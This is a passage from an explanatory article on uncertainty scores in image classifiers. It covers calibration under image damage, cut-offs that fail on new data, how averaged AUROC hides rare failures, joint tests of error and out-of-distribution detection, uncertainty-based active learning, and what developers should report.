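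Calibration offers some protection. If the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy even on damaged images, the hospital can accept only predictions with at least 90 per cent confidence and expect at most 10 per cent of them to be wrong, though fewer images will pass. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that calibration remained good under mild damage, and that EDL and the shallow ensemble became better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the shallow ensemble and the baseline became much worse calibrated. A developer who promises a certain error rate at a cut-off therefore has to test calibration on the new kind of image.

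Fewer studies directly test a cut-off on a different kind of data from the kind used to choose it. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, using a classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They considered a prediction acceptable only if the image was familiar and the label was right. They chose cut-offs on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits.

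The researchers measured the result with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), calculated as 2PR/(P + R) and multiplied here by 100. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that should have been accepted, and recall is the share of familiar images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The researchers compared a cut-off on the top softmax probability, a cut-off on ReAct (a score for detecting unfamiliar images) and a rule that requires an image to pass both.

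| Rule | Cut-offs chosen on the earlier mixture | Best cut-offs for the new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Both columns use the same network and test images, so the differences come from the cut-offs alone. With the rule that uses both scores, the old cut-offs lost almost a fifth of the achievable F1. The best softmax cut-off for that rule was a confidence of 0.93 on the earlier mixture and 0.37 on the new one. Finding the second value required examples of the new images.

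The two-score rule still performed best with the old cut-offs, but its performance also dropped the most. This single experiment, with one pair of mixtures, shows that a poor choice of cut-off can reduce performance more than a poor choice of score, since the best and worst rules in the first column are only 1.6 points apart.

### How a rare weakness disappears in an average

A test set may contain unfamiliar images and still fail to reveal that the score misses them. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 per cent of familiar images and wrong about all unfamiliar ones. Its errors on familiar images have an AUROC of 0.87 against the right predictions, and its errors on unfamiliar images have an AUROC of only 0.60. Because both groups of errors face the same right predictions, the AUROC for all errors together is an average weighted by the size of each group:

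AUROC = (n_f · 0.87 + n_u · 0.60) / (n_f + n_u)

Here n_f is the number of errors on familiar images and n_u is the number on unfamiliar ones. The table compares two test sets of 1,000 images. The last two rows use the same bell curves and the same kind of cut-off as before.

| | 10% unfamiliar | 1% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 720 | 792 |
| Errors on familiar images | 180 | 198 |
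| Errors on unfamiliar images | 100 | 10 |
| AUROC for all errors | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Share of unfamiliar images accepted | 82% | 82% |
| Error rate among accepted predictions | 19% | 10% |

The score is equally bad at detecting unfamiliar images in both columns, and the system accepts 82 per cent of them. With 100 such images in the test set, the overall AUROC falls clearly below 0.87, but with ten it falls by only 0.01, which a reader could easily attribute to chance.

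An AUROC of 0.86 is an accurate summary for a hospital where 1 per cent of scans will always be unfamiliar, but it becomes misleading when that share changes. If a new scanner raises the share to 10 per cent, the error rate among accepted predictions almost doubles. The AUROC also counts every error equally, although an error on a rare disease may be much worse than one on a common condition.

Reporting the two groups separately solves the problem only if each has enough images. With ten unfamiliar images, a measured AUROC of 0.60 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.79, so the test cannot distinguish a useless score from a fairly good one. With 100, the interval narrows to about 0.54 to 0.66. Researchers therefore have to collect more unfamiliar images than a random sample of everyday cases would contain.

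### Testing both kinds of failure together

Researchers have largely studied error detection and OOD detection separately. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that both fields claim to prevent undetected errors, but that each tests its methods on only some of the situations that cause them. They compared methods from both fields on six image datasets, measuring the average error rate across coverage levels (one minus the AUAC).

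Their results are for two scores from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. When testing on new classes, they left out the classifier's errors on familiar images so that the result would depend on how well the score separates new images from correctly classified ones.

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Damaged | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New members of known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
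| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis score was better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. A developer could make either score look better by choosing the test. Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat a softmax baseline across the full range of failures. The methods designed for out-of-distribution detection did better than the others mainly on images very unlike the training data.

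Their results on tissue images show that a buyer who compares methods only on familiar data can choose the one that does worse on other data. Deep Gamblers trains a classifier to hold back part of its bet when it is unsure. With an ordinary convolutional network, its score had an average error rate of 0.4 per cent on familiar tissue images, compared with 1.0 per cent for softmax. On shifted tissue images, the rates were 21.8 per cent for Deep Gamblers and 14.3 per cent for softmax. Results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain even though they are averages over ten runs.

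Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images are also a poor substitute for error detectors. Shin and Kim used several such scores to find errors on altered ImageNet sets, where every image belongs to a class the model knows. With ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, it reached 0.81, still below softmax's 0.85.

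One method combines softmax with a second score instead of replacing it. It first removes the main directions of variation from the network's features, because these mostly separate the classes and softmax already uses them. The second score is the distance, in the remaining features, between an image and correctly classified training images of the predicted class. The method converts both scores to percentiles and chooses their weights using ordinary validation images.

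The combination did at least as well as softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. The average AUROC rose by 0.009 for EfficientNet-B4, which had the weakest softmax score of the three networks presented in detail, and by less than 0.001 for ViT-B/16. The method cannot detect a confident error on an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. These results fit the earlier finding that softmax is hard to beat at error detection, but they provide little evidence about new classes because the test sets contain none.

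Li, Sha and colleagues mix familiar and unfamiliar images in one test and count every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. This reveals conflicts that separate tests can miss. SURE, a training method designed to improve error detection on familiar images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3 to 80.6 per cent. With a softmax cut-off, it also raised F1 from 67.4 to 68.1 when the unfamiliar images came from similar new classes, but lowered it from 57.0 to 53.1 when they were very different.

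The same study proposes two joint measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, for systems with one cut-off for unfamiliar images and another for likely errors. Both use the pair of cut-offs that works best on the test data. By these measures, two scores can never do worse than one of them alone, because the second cut-off can always be set so loosely that it rejects nothing. On ImageNet, though, adding any of several other scores to softmax left the best F1 unchanged.

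On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis to softmax lowered the average error rate along the curve from 24.1 to 22.6 per cent with similar new classes, and from 9.8 to 7.7 per cent with very different images. Both gains are optimistic estimates of what a user could achieve, because a user has to choose the cut-offs before seeing the test data. The experiment with handwritten digits gives a fairer estimate.

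A joint test is closer to practice than two separate ones, but its result depends on the mixture the researcher chose. A weakness can also go unnoticed in a single joint figure, as it did with the AUROC of 0.86, so researchers should also report separate results for each kind of failure.

### When the cause matters

If a user only wants the model to abstain on risky images, a good score for total uncertainty is enough, as Chow's rule implies. The cause of the uncertainty matters when it affects what the user should do next. For example, repeating a scan may help if the first one was blurred, but it won't help if the scan was sharp and the disease is unfamiliar to the model. The cause also seems to matter in active learning, where an epistemic score should guide labelling better than total uncertainty because it avoids selecting inherently ambiguous images.

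Hofman and colleagues tested this in *probly* and found otherwise. They started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 more in each round, for ten rounds on two tabular datasets and nine on CIFAR-10. After each round, they retrained the model and measured its performance. Total uncertainty was consistently better than epistemic uncertainty on the tabular data, and at least as good on CIFAR-10.

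Margin sampling, which is even simpler, was the best way to choose examples. It selects those with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 has a margin of 0.05, and one with 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 has a margin of 0.20. Margin sampling picks the first, although the second has a lower top probability and a higher entropy.

On the tabular data, no uncertainty method beat the ordinary model with margin sampling, and most did no better than the ordinary model with randomly chosen examples. The strongest uncertainty methods were calibration methods, which represent only aleatoric uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric scores are high near class boundaries, where new labels are especially useful.

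On CIFAR-10, three ensemble-based methods clearly beat the ordinary network with margin sampling, but they matched it even with randomly chosen images. Most of their advantage came from better predictions rather than better selection of images. Without the random comparison, a developer could have presented these results as evidence that the ensembles' uncertainty scores identify what the network has not learned.

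Despite these results, the cause of uncertainty may matter for labelling. CIFAR-10 has few truly ambiguous images, so selecting by total uncertainty wastes few labels there. But if a quarter of the 1,000 scans with the highest total uncertainty in a hospital archive were unreadable, labelling them would yield only 750 useful labels. A good epistemic score could do better by avoiding the unreadable scans. Many epistemic scores, however, rank images almost like total uncertainty, so they would select nearly the same scans and waste nearly as many labels. Hofman and colleagues say the problem may lie in practice rather than in principle, because a selection strategy can only be as good as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

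### What a developer should report

The right test depends on what the developer claims. For each claim, the table gives a test and the comparison needed to interpret the result.

| Claim | Test | Needed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The score finds errors on familiar images | AUROC for correctness, with the classifier's accuracy | 0.5 for guessing, and the softmax score for the same predictions |
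| Abstaining makes the system accurate enough | Accuracy at the planned coverage | Accuracy without abstaining, and with a perfect ranking |
| The cut-off works elsewhere | Error rate and share accepted at a cut-off fixed in advance, for each kind of changed image | The same two figures on familiar images |
| The score recognises unfamiliar images | A separate AUROC for each kind, near and far, with the number of images | 0.5 for guessing, and the softmax score |
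| The score recognises ambiguous images | Rank correlation with the disagreement among several annotators | 0 for guessing, the softmax score, and the ceiling set by ties and few votes |
| Two scores identify the cause | Each score on both specialised tasks | The other score, and total uncertainty |
| The score helps to choose images for labelling | Accuracy after each round of labelling | Random choice and margin sampling with the same network |

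Rounding can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, a computer may store many different top probabilities as exactly 1, which erases their order. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened even at the usual 32-bit precision. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for correctness was 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits. A new score could therefore appear to beat softmax by 0.09 solely because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit logits or applying temperature scaling before the softmax.

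Few users need every row. A hospital that uses one scanner and sends all doubtful scans to a specialist mainly needs the first three, repeated whenever the equipment or the patients change. If scans may show diseases outside the classifier's list, the hospital also needs the fourth, with examples of such diseases.
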